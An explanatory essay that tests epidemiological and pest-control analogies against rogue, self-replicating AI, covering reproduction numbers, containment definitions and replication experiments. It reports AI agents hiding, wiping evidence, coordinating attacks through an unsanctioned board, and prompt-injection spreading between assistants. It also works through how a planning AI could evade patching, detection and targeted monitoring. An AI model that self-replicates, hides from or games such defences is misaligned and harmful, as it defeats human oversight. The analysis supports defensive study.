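# Pathogen and pest analogies for misaligned AI: what holds and what fails when the adversary can plan

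## The analogy, and what containment and elimination mean

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If such systems escaped onto computers their developers do not control, people might hold them in check, wipe them out, or fail to do either. Writers who try to predict the outcome often turn to epidemiology and pest control, because people in both fields have long experience with things that multiply, spread and survive attempts to remove them. Writers can also borrow ready-made conclusions from these fields, such as that an outbreak shrinks once each case produces fewer than one new case on average, and that very small populations often die out by themselves.

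These conclusions may not apply to AI. A virus cannot anticipate a vaccination campaign and a beetle cannot bargain with a farmer, but an AI system might do something close to both. Before asking which lessons from disease and pests hold up, it helps to know who draws on them, what would count as containing or eliminating AI, and how to tell a sound analogy from a misleading one.

### Who uses the analogy

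Some uses of the analogy are little more than an image. *Import AI 467*, the August 2026 issue of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes the future internet as an ecology of attacking and defending AI agents, in which people may have to release their own agents as "white blood cells". *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposes a "digital immune system" for the United States, in which AI models would learn what normal activity looks like in a power grid or a DNA-synthesis laboratory, then flag and contain whatever deviates from it.

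Other papers borrow mathematics from biology. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) treat misaligned agents as a population that gains and loses members, and ask when it stays contained and when it takes off. They present the result as a toy theory and do not say whether any current population is near the point of takeoff. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) applies a model of natural selection in which individual AI instances are the organisms and their habitat consists of markets, energy and hardware supply, law and the human population. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage.

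Two essays from early 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish informally, fall somewhere in between. *Persona Parasitology* concerns AI personas that spread between users and models through text. It uses the biology of parasites to predict, among other things, that different routes of transmission should produce distinct strains, and it suggests late 2026 as a fair time to check its predictions. *Personality Self-Replicators* concerns AI agents that copy themselves from server to server. It compares them to computer viruses and argues that defenders might quash such a population early but find it very hard to remove later.

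The more we borrow from biology, the greater the risk of error. Clark's argument would be much the same with "guards" instead of "white blood cells", but borrowing a population equation means adopting its assumptions too. The basic version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, for instance, gives every agent the same chance of being lost in each period, regardless of population size. They note that larger populations might face a higher risk of detection, and that an extended model could allow for it.

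### Rogue AI, copies and model files

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of its developer or operator and acts against their intentions. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) understood why people use such language but thought it risky, because the agents in a case involving the AI company Anthropic had only done what humans told them to do. The definition partly meets that objection, since it implies nothing about an AI's inner life and excludes agents that do damage at their operator's request. Those cases are misuse, and the remedy begins with the operator.

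A copy is one running instance of an AI system that can act on its own and help start further instances. Crawley and Tanaka use a similar count, in which copying a model's files, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to the population only if it produces another active system that can contribute to later growth. They count a controller and its subagents as one if they act as one system. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* instead defines an instance as a fixed quantity of computing power, enough to run one reference model, so a larger deployed model comprises several instances and population size measures computing power.

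In a forecast, a rogue population's total computing power gives a better idea of how much it could do, while the number of independent systems gives a better idea of how hard it would be to remove, because defenders must find every system that could start the population again. Losing a few large data centres might reduce the population's computing power by 99 percent but hardly change the number of independent systems.

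Finally, a trained AI model is stored as one or more files containing the numbers that training produced, called parameters or weights. Many leading developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Stored weights do nothing by themselves and are not a copy in the sense above, but anyone who has them and a suitable computer can turn them into one.

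### The Dahlem ladder, translated

In ordinary speech, people use "contained", "eliminated" and "eradicated" interchangeably. Public health had the same problem, and in March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases set out a hierarchy of five goals. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* reports the definitions, which differ in whether the target is the illness or the infection, how far it must fall, over what area, and whether the effort can ever stop.

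| Goal in 1997 | What it requires | Dowdle's example | Counterpart for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease at a locally acceptable level; effort continues | Diarrhoeal diseases | Containment: rogue copies persist, but continuing effort keeps their number and powers below a harmful level |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the illness in a defined area; effort continues | Neonatal tetanus | Containment at its strictest: rogue copies may run, but they do no damage in the area |
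| Elimination of infections | No new infections in a defined area; effort continues, to prevent a return | Measles, poliomyelitis | Elimination: no rogue copy runs in a given network or territory, though keeping new ones out still takes effort |
| Eradication | No new infections anywhere, permanently; measures can stop | Smallpox | Eradication: no rogue copy runs anywhere, and the special measures against it can stop |
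| Extinction | The agent exists neither in nor outside the laboratory | None | Extinction: no copy remains even in storage |

Containment can apply to rogue AI too, but the threshold has to cover what the copies can do as well as how many there are. A health ministry can set an acceptable level for diarrhoeal disease as a number of cases, because one year's cases are much like the next year's. Rogue copies need not be alike. Ten copies of a very capable model could do more harm than ten thousand copies of a weak one, and a copy may gain money, access or better tools without the count changing.

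Neonatal tetanus shows why the workshop separated the illness from the infection. The bacterium lives in soil, and no health service tries to remove it. Instead, vaccination and clean deliveries protect newborns from it. A country could take the same approach to rogue AI by hardening its banks, hospitals and power stations until copies running elsewhere can't damage them. It might well announce that it had eliminated the problem, even though all those copies could still be running.

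Elimination in the stricter sense applies to an area with defined boundaries. For disease, the area is usually a country or a continent. For AI it could also be a country, but a cloud provider's data centres or a company's internal network would often make more sense, because one organisation can inspect every machine there and decide what runs on it. In both cases, elimination can be undone by reintroduction from outside the area. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of definitions of malaria elimination, traces the official distinction between elimination and eradication to a 1982 report on an international conference about eradicating infectious diseases. That report called elimination "reversible by importation of infection from other areas".

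A small group that included Dowdle met in Atlanta in June 1998 and recommended that the public health field consider dropping "elimination". It would speak instead of degrees of control leading, where feasible, to eradication, which could then be regional. According to the CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, many practitioners found the distinction between elimination and eradication difficult to convey, and in many languages the two words are synonyms. The group also called phrases such as "elimination of the disease as a public health problem" imprecise. The distinction is still worth keeping for AI because it separates a claim that a network operator could make about its own machines from a claim about every machine in the world.

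The analogy is weaker for eradication, which requires that the agent no longer infect anyone and that measures against it no longer be needed. According to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, a 2023 systematic review, smallpox is the only human disease targeted for eradication that has met both conditions. Rogue AI could conceivably meet the first on a particular day. The second is much harder to meet because "rogue" describes what a copy does and who controls it, which can't be determined from the model file. The same open-weight model may be running legitimately on thousands of computers while one copy runs out of control on another. After the rogue copy is removed, the weights needed to run another are still available.

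Ordinary computer security could still satisfy the second half if it became good enough that a newly started rogue copy could achieve nothing. Special measures against rogue AI could then end, while everyday security continued. That would count as eradication, though it would depend more on secure systems than on the absence of the threat.

Extinction is a stricter standard still, and the gap is wider for AI than in biology. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold smallpox virus, which is why Dowdle could give no example of extinction. But the known stocks are in two guarded places, and reviving an epidemic from them would take specialist handling. A model file can be copied perfectly onto any number of private disks, and running it requires only a sufficiently powerful computer. Extinction is at least imaginable for a closed model whose weights escaped once, though investigators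 would have to find the stolen files and the developer would have to delete its own. For a popular open-weight model, it is hard to see how anyone could achieve extinction or know that they had. A person can therefore reasonably give a fair probability to no copy running and almost none to no copy existing.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, that keep their individual character in text files of about 50 kilobytes and reason with whatever language model they can reach. Making these agents extinct would mean deleting those small text files, rather than a model file, from every place that might hold them.

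Dowdle's report also gives three main indicators that a disease can be eradicated. First, an effective intervention can interrupt transmission. Second, practical diagnostic tools are sensitive enough to find infections that could spread. Third, humans are essential to the agent's life cycle, so it has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment. For both disease and AI, a reservoir is a place where the pathogen or stored model persists out of reach of the measures taken against it. Open-weight models do badly on the third indicator because any private disk could be a reservoir. Dowdle adds that a reservoir can be overcome if an effective tool can reach it, which for open-weight models would mean searching the world's private storage. He also notes that a disease judged ineradicable today may later be judged differently.

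### Blind replicators and strategic adversaries

Most knowledge in epidemiology and pest control concerns blind replicators, such as viruses, insect pests and ordinary computer worms, which copy themselves without foreseeing what others will do. They can still be formidable, and they can change because variants that happen to survive a treatment leave more descendants. A strategic adversary predicts the defender's moves and chooses its own accordingly. *Persona Parasitology* includes this difference in its own list of weaknesses, noting that biological parasites "don't strategise", whereas language models have something like reasoning, so they could adapt faster and in a more directed way than natural selection allows.

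The line between blind replicators and strategic adversaries is not perfectly sharp. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that uses an open-weight language model to plan a separate attack for each machine it meets, and to revise the plan when an attempt fails. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks from the day its author releases it. The experimental worm is more than a blind replicator, but it falls short of a full strategic adversary because it reasoned about the machine it was attacking and not about the people who might be hunting it, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

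Rogue AI agents could also both plan and evolve. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that each agent tries to solve the problems in its way, while selection acts on the whole population, so the agents that spread best become more common whether or not any of them intended it. Lessons about selection from pathogens and pests may therefore still apply to AI, even where lessons that assume unthinking behaviour fail.

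Five differences between rogue AI and the blind replicators of biology could upset a borrowed conclusion:

- Planning. An AI can reason about what its opponents will do and prepare for it, for example by lying low until a search ends. A pathogen meets each new drug unprepared, and any resistance is already there by chance or arises later.
- Coordination. Copies can share discoveries and divide up work. In July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported from an independent review. That review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined how the agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had sanctioned.
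- Bargaining. An AI can make offers and threats, and people can accept them. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects that some humans would help such agents to spread, for money, out of misguided ideology, or because the agents persuaded them.
- Imitation of legitimate activity. An AI can pass for an ordinary customer, employee or program. Agents running on an Anthropic model created fake profiles and wiped the evidence of their attacks on service providers during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Fortune.
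- Copying speed. A file crosses the world in seconds or hours, while a virus needs a host and an insect needs a season. The text files that define an OpenClaw agent take about a second to upload, even over a slow home connection.

Nature has rough equivalents for some of these. Cuckoos lay eggs that pass for another bird's, and bacteria exchange signals. But such abilities took many generations to evolve, and a cuckoo cannot think of a new disguise for its eggs as soon as the old one fails. Copying speed separates AI from viruses and beetles but not from ordinary computer worms, which already spread very fast without being able to plan. Where a conclusion fails because of speed alone, the history of computer worms may be a better guide than the history of disease.

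### A test for borrowed conclusions

A list of similarities and differences does not settle much. For example, listing the ways a rogue AI does and does not resemble measles would not tell us whether vaccination has a counterpart. Philosophers of science have worked on how to judge analogies for a century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys their answers.

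John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two domains the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Mary Hesse, who developed the idea in the 1960s, added that an analogy becomes unacceptable once an essential property of the familiar domain is found among the differences. In her example, physicists had based the theory of heat conduction on a comparison with flowing fluid. It was central to the theory of fluids that the amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, so the comparison lost its support when physicists found that heat is not conserved.

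The weakness of Hesse's rule is that it applies to the comparison as a whole, whatever the comparison is used for. Paul Bartha's 2010 version applies to one argument at a time. We first state the connection that makes the conclusion true in the familiar domain, then check whether anything that connection relies on is known to be missing in the new domain.

A geometry example shows the procedure. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and we want to know whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, so counting differences would not help. Instead, we check whether the proof for rectangles also works for boxes. A rectangle's two side lengths have a fixed sum, and its area is their product, which is largest when they are equal. A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has three different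 faces, with areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. These add up to half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. Three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the volume is largest when the faces are equal, which makes the box a cube. The proof carries over despite the extra dimension because its reasoning does not depend on there being only two.

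One can test whether a conclusion from disease or pest control applies to rogue AI by listing the premises that support it and checking each against the five differences. The conclusion carries over only if the reasoning behind it does not depend on any of those differences.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, would doubt that any such recipe is enough. He argues that no general schema makes an analogy good, and that each analogy depends on particular facts about the thing under study. That is a fair warning about the test's limits. A conclusion that passes deserves serious attention but still needs support from evidence about actual AI systems. If a conclusion fails, it may still be true, but biology is no longer a reason to believe it.

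A territory free of infection must keep up its defences for as long as the infection survives elsewhere. This rule rests on three premises: the agent persists outside the territory, traffic connects the two, and an arriving case can multiply. None of these depends on whether the agent can think, so the rule also applies to rogue AI. Planning, coordination, imitation and speed would only make re-entry easier. A rogue AI, unlike a pathogen, could promise to stay out, but somebody would have to keep checking that it did, which is itself a continuing measure. A company that clears its network of rogue copies should therefore expect to go on guarding it.

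The rule that defenders can stop a worm by repairing the flaws it exploits holds up less well. It assumes that the worm has a fixed set of ways in and that patches can close them all, but a worm that can plan can look for new ones. Guan and colleagues accept that patching has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of computer worms, and public health similarly cuts off a disease's route of transmission. On an isolated network of 33 machines, however, their experimental worm copied itself to about 20 on average within a week, and it exploited some flaws that became public only after its language model had finished training. Closing one way in led it to look for another. Each patch still removes one path, and the worm cannot reach a machine with no connection to the network, however well it reasons. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend wider use of network isolation, along with better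 detection and the use of similar AI to find and repair weaknesses first.

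## Reproduction numbers, immunity and copying speed

Patching a computer also protects its neighbours, because a worm that cannot get into one machine cannot use it to attack the next. Vaccination works in the same way, and epidemiologists can calculate what share of a population must be immune before an outbreak dies out. A similar figure for rogue AI would be useful to network operators, but the calculation assumes that an outbreak finds its next victims at random, and a strategic adversary can choose its targets.

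### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case produces before it ends. For rogue AI, a case is a copy, and it ends when someone shuts it down, its machine fails or it loses access to computing power. A hundred copies would produce 200 successors and then 400 in the next generation if R is 2, but 50 and then 25 if R is 0.5.

A population shrinks whenever losses exceed additions, and this is only bookkeeping:

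copies tomorrow = copies today + additions − losses

The rule that a population shrinks when it loses more members than it adds also holds for AI. A rogue AI that starts eight copies a day and loses ten has two fewer each day, however cleverly it placed the eight. Planning, bargaining and speed can affect the total only by changing how many copies it adds or loses.

The rule does not settle whether defenders can make losses exceed additions, which is the hard part. It also needs care when new copies come from outside the population. Suppose R is 0.8, but in every generation people start ten new rogue copies from downloaded open weights. The population then settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 copies. Defenders would have contained the population, but they could not eliminate it by lowering R further, because ten new copies would still arrive each generation.

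*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) splits R into parts for AI agents that pick up unsafe plans from one another. R0 is the value of R at the start of an outbreak, when every potential host is still susceptible. When all agents are alike, the paper's formula is R0 = *d* × *q*. Here *d* is the average number of agents that receive the plan from one rogue agent before it corrects itself or someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient acts on the plan. Defenders can lower *d* by cutting contacts or catching rogue agents sooner, and *q* by making recipients harder to lead astray.

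### Herd immunity when the attacker can choose

Immunity lowers R because some contacts come to nothing. Suppose a share *p* of hosts is immune and contacts fall on hosts at random. Each contact then reaches a susceptible host with probability 1 − *p*, so

R = R0 × (1 − *p*)

The outbreak shrinks when this is below 1. Rearranging gives the herd immunity threshold:

*p* > 1 − 1/R0

Textbooks usually put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 92 to 94 percent. When that many people are immune, the few who aren't are also fairly safe, because most chains of infection that would have reached them stop at someone who is immune.

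For a worm with an R0 of 4 on a network of a million machines, the threshold is 75 percent. If the owners have patched 80 percent, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and one initial infection leads on average to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 infected machines, including the first. Almost all of the 200,000 unpatched machines escape infection, protected only by the patched machines around them.

Suppose the same worm can detect which machines lack the patch. It attacks only those machines, so R stays near 4. The outbreak grows from 1 machine to 4 to 16, adds about 65,000 in the eighth generation and infects the remaining vulnerable machines in the ninth. With the same patching, the worm infects 200,000 machines instead of five.

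The attacker needs only a little of this ability. If it aims one attempt in sixteen at a machine it knows to be unpatched and makes the other fifteen at random, R is 4 × (1/16 + 15/16 × 0.2) = 1. If it aims a larger share of its attempts at such machines, R rises above 1 and the outbreak grows.

Computer worms did not fit the assumption of random contact well, even long before AI. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article, reports that the Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked devices, scanned the internet and tried default passwords on the devices it found. Failed attempts used almost no resources, so each infected device could make a great many. This makes R0 very large, and at an R0 of 1,000 the herd immunity threshold is 99.9 percent. Speed alone can therefore make herd immunity unattainable in practice. Planning makes containment harder still, because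 an AI might work out which machines are vulnerable without running a scan that would reveal its presence.

Patching still limits how far a worm can spread, because a worm cannot infect more vulnerable machines than it can reach. Among a million reachable machines, raising the patched share from 80 to 99 percent lowers that limit from 200,000 to 10,000. Each patch removes one more machine from the pool, so patching is worthwhile at every level of coverage, but there is no longer a threshold past which the remaining unpatched machines are safe. The number of unpatched machines an attacker can reach is more useful to a defender than the percentage patched, since a high percentage can still leave many machines exposed. The limit can rise if the attacker finds a new flaw.

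Defenders can deliberately make an attacker waste some effort again by setting up honeypots, which are decoy machines that look vulnerable and report whoever attacks them. An attacker that picks targets by how they look then has to allow for the chance that the easiest ones are traps, and checking takes time and may expose it.

### When a low R is a choice

The measured R of a blind replicator shows roughly how well it can spread in present conditions. If R falls from 3 to 1.1 after a round of vaccination, officials can reasonably credit the vaccine once they have ruled out other causes, such as the weather. A strategic adversary might produce the same fall by deciding to slow down.

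An AI could have good reason to spread more slowly than it is able to. Suppose each attempt to infect a machine carries a 1 percent chance of revealing the whole operation. The chance that nobody has noticed is 82 percent after 20 attempts, but only about 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰) after 200. An AI that values staying hidden might therefore stop at 20 and wait, even if it could make 200. Some infections also lie dormant for years, but pathogens cannot learn about a screening programme and decide to lie dormant because of it.

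A low R in the wild is therefore weak evidence that rogue copies lack the ability to spread quickly. To measure that ability, researchers have to tell a model to spread in a closed environment and count how often it succeeds. This works only if the model does not hold back there too.

### What the replication experiments found

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), an early set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately checked four abilities needed for self-replication: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, installing a model on new computers and staying running. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. But a replicator has to complete all the steps in a row, so even modest failure rates at each step can make overall success unlikely.

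In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported tests of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told an agent to break into a second machine and set up a working AI model there, along with the software that lets a model act. A run succeeded only if the new model answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6 percent). Opus 4.5, from that November, succeeded in 16 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36 (81 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of runs. The newest of these models came out in March 2026, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

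The 81 percent is for Opus installing an open-weight model from the Qwen family rather than copying itself, because Opus runs on Anthropic's servers and has no access to its own weights. When Qwen models tried to copy themselves, the best succeeded in 33 percent of runs and the worst in none. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part, and the largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

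A copy's R is the number of attempts it makes before it stops running, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. These percentages give only the chance of success. At 33 percent, a copy needs just over three attempts to replace itself, and at 6 percent it needs about 17. Copies with a mediocre success rate can therefore still multiply if they last long enough to keep trying, and defenders can stop even a very capable model from multiplying if they find its copies quickly.

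Palisade's team also had new copies carry out attacks themselves. In one demonstration, a single instruction started a chain that ran from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The researchers had set up each copy's next target in advance, with one easy flaw and no layers of defence. The chain shows that a copy can produce a working copy, but it provides little evidence of how many victims a copy would find by itself.

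Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, made a related objection. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that he compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. That is a fair point about R, since monitoring would foil attempts and shorten the life of each copy. It does less to explain the rise in success rates, because the test's defenses stayed equally weak from May 2025 to February 2026, while the success rate of Anthropic's models rose more than thirteenfold.

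The worm that Guan and colleagues built copied itself to about 20 of 33 machines in a week. The network was more varied, with servers, office computers and small devices that had flaws common in real companies. Over 15 runs, the worm correctly identified 31 vulnerabilities on average and gained high-level access to 23 machines. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations, and the average was five. A constant R of about 1.5 over five generations would give about 20 copies in total, although the true R probably started higher and fell as uninfected machines ran out.

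Clark puts the worm's success rate at about 80 percent for detecting a vulnerability, 53 percent for exploiting it and 88 percent for copying itself with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives about 37 percent for a full attack. The worm still spread to most of the network, presumably because it could try again after a failure. Only infected machines with a graphics processor ran the language model, and weaker devices sent their queries to those machines, so the count of infected machines overstates the number of independent systems.

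In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether a replicator could do without powerful machines and spread across cheap internet-connected devices of the kind people leave plugged in and forget (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). In the most complete test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to spread a smaller model across an isolated network of eight devices. The smaller model reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The devices were simulated in software, and anyone could enter them without a password, which Centrum.cz calls the weakest point of the demonstration. As in Palisade's tests of closed models, the model copied a different model rather than itself.

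The researchers also ran a model of 26 billion parameters on real hardware, dividing it among fifteen television boxes that cost $55 each. 华尔街见闻 reports that they arranged this by hand and that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so this is about one word every three seconds. Setting up a smaller model took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours. This is why Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

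In these tests, when a nine-billion-parameter model passed its notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up on new hardware rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent. This has no close parallel in epidemiology, where researchers expect R to fall during an outbreak as susceptible hosts run out. Because each generation could start from what the last one had learned, an estimate of R from the first few generations might be too low for later ones.

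Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it. He told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis, according to the Otago Daily Times. The same article quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who sees Anthropic's scenario as more of a hypothetical than a prediction and says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

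Anthropic's own estimates support Martin about power. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of such boxes, infected more than 2 million devices at its peak. At fifteen devices per copy, a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would match at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, which a single small company can own. Such a network might therefore do only modest harm, but it would be very hard to eliminate, because defenders would have to clear 133,000 separate systems from homes around the world. Only stronger models can complete the process now, but this is limited reassurance because Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026.

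### What a day's delay costs

R measures spread per generation and doesn't account for how long a generation takes. With an R of 4, cases double twice per generation, which means every week if a generation lasts two weeks and every hour if it lasts two hours. The same vaccine or patch might stop the slower outbreak but arrive too late for the faster one.

Palisade's simulated upper bound is 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is about 13.7 doublings, or one roughly every 53 minutes. The real chain across four servers averaged a similar 54 minutes per step. The table compares the simulated doubling time with the two slower cases.

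| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in one day | Growth in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | Palisade's simulated upper bound | 27 doublings, or about 170 million-fold | Hosts run out first |
| About 38 hours | Guan and colleagues, averaged over a seven-day run | 55 percent | About 21-fold |
| Three days | An example of the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect | 26 percent | Fivefold |

The first row holds only if vulnerable machines do not run out. Starting from one copy, 27 doublings would need well over 100 million of them, each with hardware like the data-centre processors in Palisade's tests, so growth would slow long before that. The upper bound is useful mainly for the first few hours, when even a small number of vulnerable servers leaves room to double.

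The required removal rates differ just as much. To keep a population that doubles every three days from growing, defenders must remove about 21 percent of the copies each day. Human teams could conceivably do that if they knew where to look. If the population doubles every 53 minutes, defenders must remove half of all copies in that time, which is too short for people to confer. Only automatic measures, or dividing the network into isolated parts beforehand, would take effect soon enough.

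A slow replicator gives defenders time to respond only once they have noticed it. Centrum.cz points out that slowness may not help them, because device owners would not know that anything was running on their devices. With a three-day doubling time, 60 unnoticed days allow 20 doublings, enough to turn one copy into about a million if there are enough hosts. A planner that spreads slowly to stay hidden may therefore end up with a larger population than one that spreads fast and is detected on the first day.

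The slow case might also speed up. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that future systems could target data-centre processors, although the company's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. If a population did move from televisions to servers, a forecast that assumed a three-day doubling time throughout would miss the change.

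### A few spreaders

In many disease outbreaks, a small minority of cases causes most of the infections, and most cases infect nobody. Epidemiologists call this superspreading. If health officials can find the few people or places responsible, they can prevent far more infections by acting there than by spreading the same effort over everyone.

Something similar happens among AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports on simulated groups in which each person has an AI assistant that reads and writes documents. An attacker plants an instruction in one document. An assistant that reads the document may store the instruction in memory and write it into later documents, where other assistants pick it up. This is contagion between agents rather than replication, because no model copies itself, but R has the same meaning.

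In the largest simulations, with 30 assistants each, the instruction reached between 60 and 100 percent of them. Assistants infected early passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and R fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The most prolific 20 percent of infected assistants caused 69 percent of transmissions, and 53 percent of infected assistants infected no one. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly and, through them and others, led to 22 of the 30 infections.

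So the pattern carries over, at least in simulation, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* accordingly suggests screening the most widely shared documents first. This advice also assumes that the spreaders stay where they are once defenders start to watch them. They did in the simulations, because people's work determined who read what and the planted instruction did not affect this.

Suppose R is 2 and the same shares hold. A hundred infected agents cause 200 new infections. The top 20 agents cause 138 of these, and the other 80 cause 62. If defenders block the top 20 completely, R drops to 0.62 and the outbreak shrinks.

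An adversary that knows about the watch can tell its best spreaders to infect only as many others as an ordinary agent does, about 0.78 each. R for the whole population is then 0.78, so the outbreak shrinks even if the defenders catch no one. To make it grow again, the adversary must raise its ordinary agents' average above 1, an increase of more than about 28%. If it could somehow raise every agent to 2, R would return to 2, and blocking any 20 of the 100 agents would lower it only to 1.6.

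A planner can share the spreading more evenly if a few agents did most of it out of habit. But other agents cannot simply take over if those few had something scarce, such as a wide readership or a powerful processor. The worm of Guan and colleagues had this weakness because its weaker devices depended on machines with graphics processors. Guarding those machines closely would be sensible even against an opponent that knew about the guard, although a single captured machine could serve many devices.

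A planner can also exploit superspreading by seeking out well-connected agents before anyone is watching. The general version of Wu and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving each pair of agent types its own transmission rate. In the example above, if half of new infections, rather than a fifth, reach top spreaders, R rises from 2 to about 3.8. These few agents are both the attacker's best targets and the best places for defenders to look, so which side reaches them first matters a good deal.

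Wu and colleagues tested how likely an exposed agent is to go along with a bad plan, using 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. The four models in the main comparison took that action in 0 to 5 percent of cases when doing ordinary work, but in 40 to 95 percent when they inherited a half-finished task in which a predecessor was about to take it. An agent that almost never starts such a plan may thus readily continue one. If *q* were really 40 to 95 percent, a rogue agent would need to reach only 1.1 to 2.5 others for R to pass 1. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R from their results in this way, because they did not measure the number of contacts or any onward spread.

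The number of contacts could be large wherever many agents read the same thing. About 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned message board behind the attack on Hugging Face, so a plan posted there could have reached far more agents than any single agent would meet during its own task. Defenders who know of such a board can watch it or close it, regardless of which agents are posting. Agents that expected this could open another board, but the others would have to find it, and nobody has yet established how so many agents found the first one.

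## Small populations and the Allee effect

In the examples so far, R has depended on the hosts, the defences and the attacker's choices, but not on the number of attackers. Many animals, however, do worse when few of their own kind are nearby. Ecologists call this the Allee effect after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. In the strong form of the effect, a population below a critical size shrinks until it dies out, even if it has plenty of food and space.

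If the Allee effect held for rogue AI, defenders would not have to find the last copy, usually the hardest, because the remaining copies would dwindle once enough were gone. Whether that would happen depends on why small populations fail.

### Why small populations die out

Animals in a sparse population have trouble finding mates. *Seasonal reproduction leads to population collapse and an Allee effect* (Sun and de Roos, 2017) lists two other common causes of the Allee effect: small groups defend themselves less well against predators, and animals that hunt together catch less when there are few of them. Small populations also inbreed, which brings together harmful genes that usually stay masked.

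Bad luck also matters more in a small population. Ten insects might all hatch male, or one flood might kill them all. *The spread of non-native species*, a 2025 review, lists such accidents among the main reasons a few newly arrived animals may fail to establish themselves. Luck can threaten a small population even when its members do as well, on average, as those of a large one.

The critical size can be in the hundreds. In *ASCENT*, a simulation of animals on the island of Príncipe, populations that started with fewer than about 300 individuals died out, while larger ones recovered. This threshold emerged from where the animals lived and their chances of mating and surviving, and was not set by the programmers.

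Real introductions are less predictable. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,466 recorded bird introductions, of which 744 failed. But it also describes five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, whose descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades.

### How pest managers use the threshold

*Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions* (Tobin, Berec and Liebhold, 2011) reviews ways to use the Allee effect to control pests. Managers can reduce a pest population below its existing Allee threshold, or raise the threshold by making it harder for the pests to mate or cooperate.

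Sterile males do the latter. If managers release 9,000 sterile males among 1,000 wild ones, about one mating in ten is fertile. Once only 100 wild males remain, the same release leaves about one mating in ninety fertile. The method works better as the pest becomes rarer, whereas traps catch fewer animals. In a review of insect eradication, Liebhold, Berec and colleagues see the Allee effect as the link between several newer methods. But *Combining tactics to exploit allee effects for eradication of alien insect populations* says only that extinction becomes "more probable" below the threshold.

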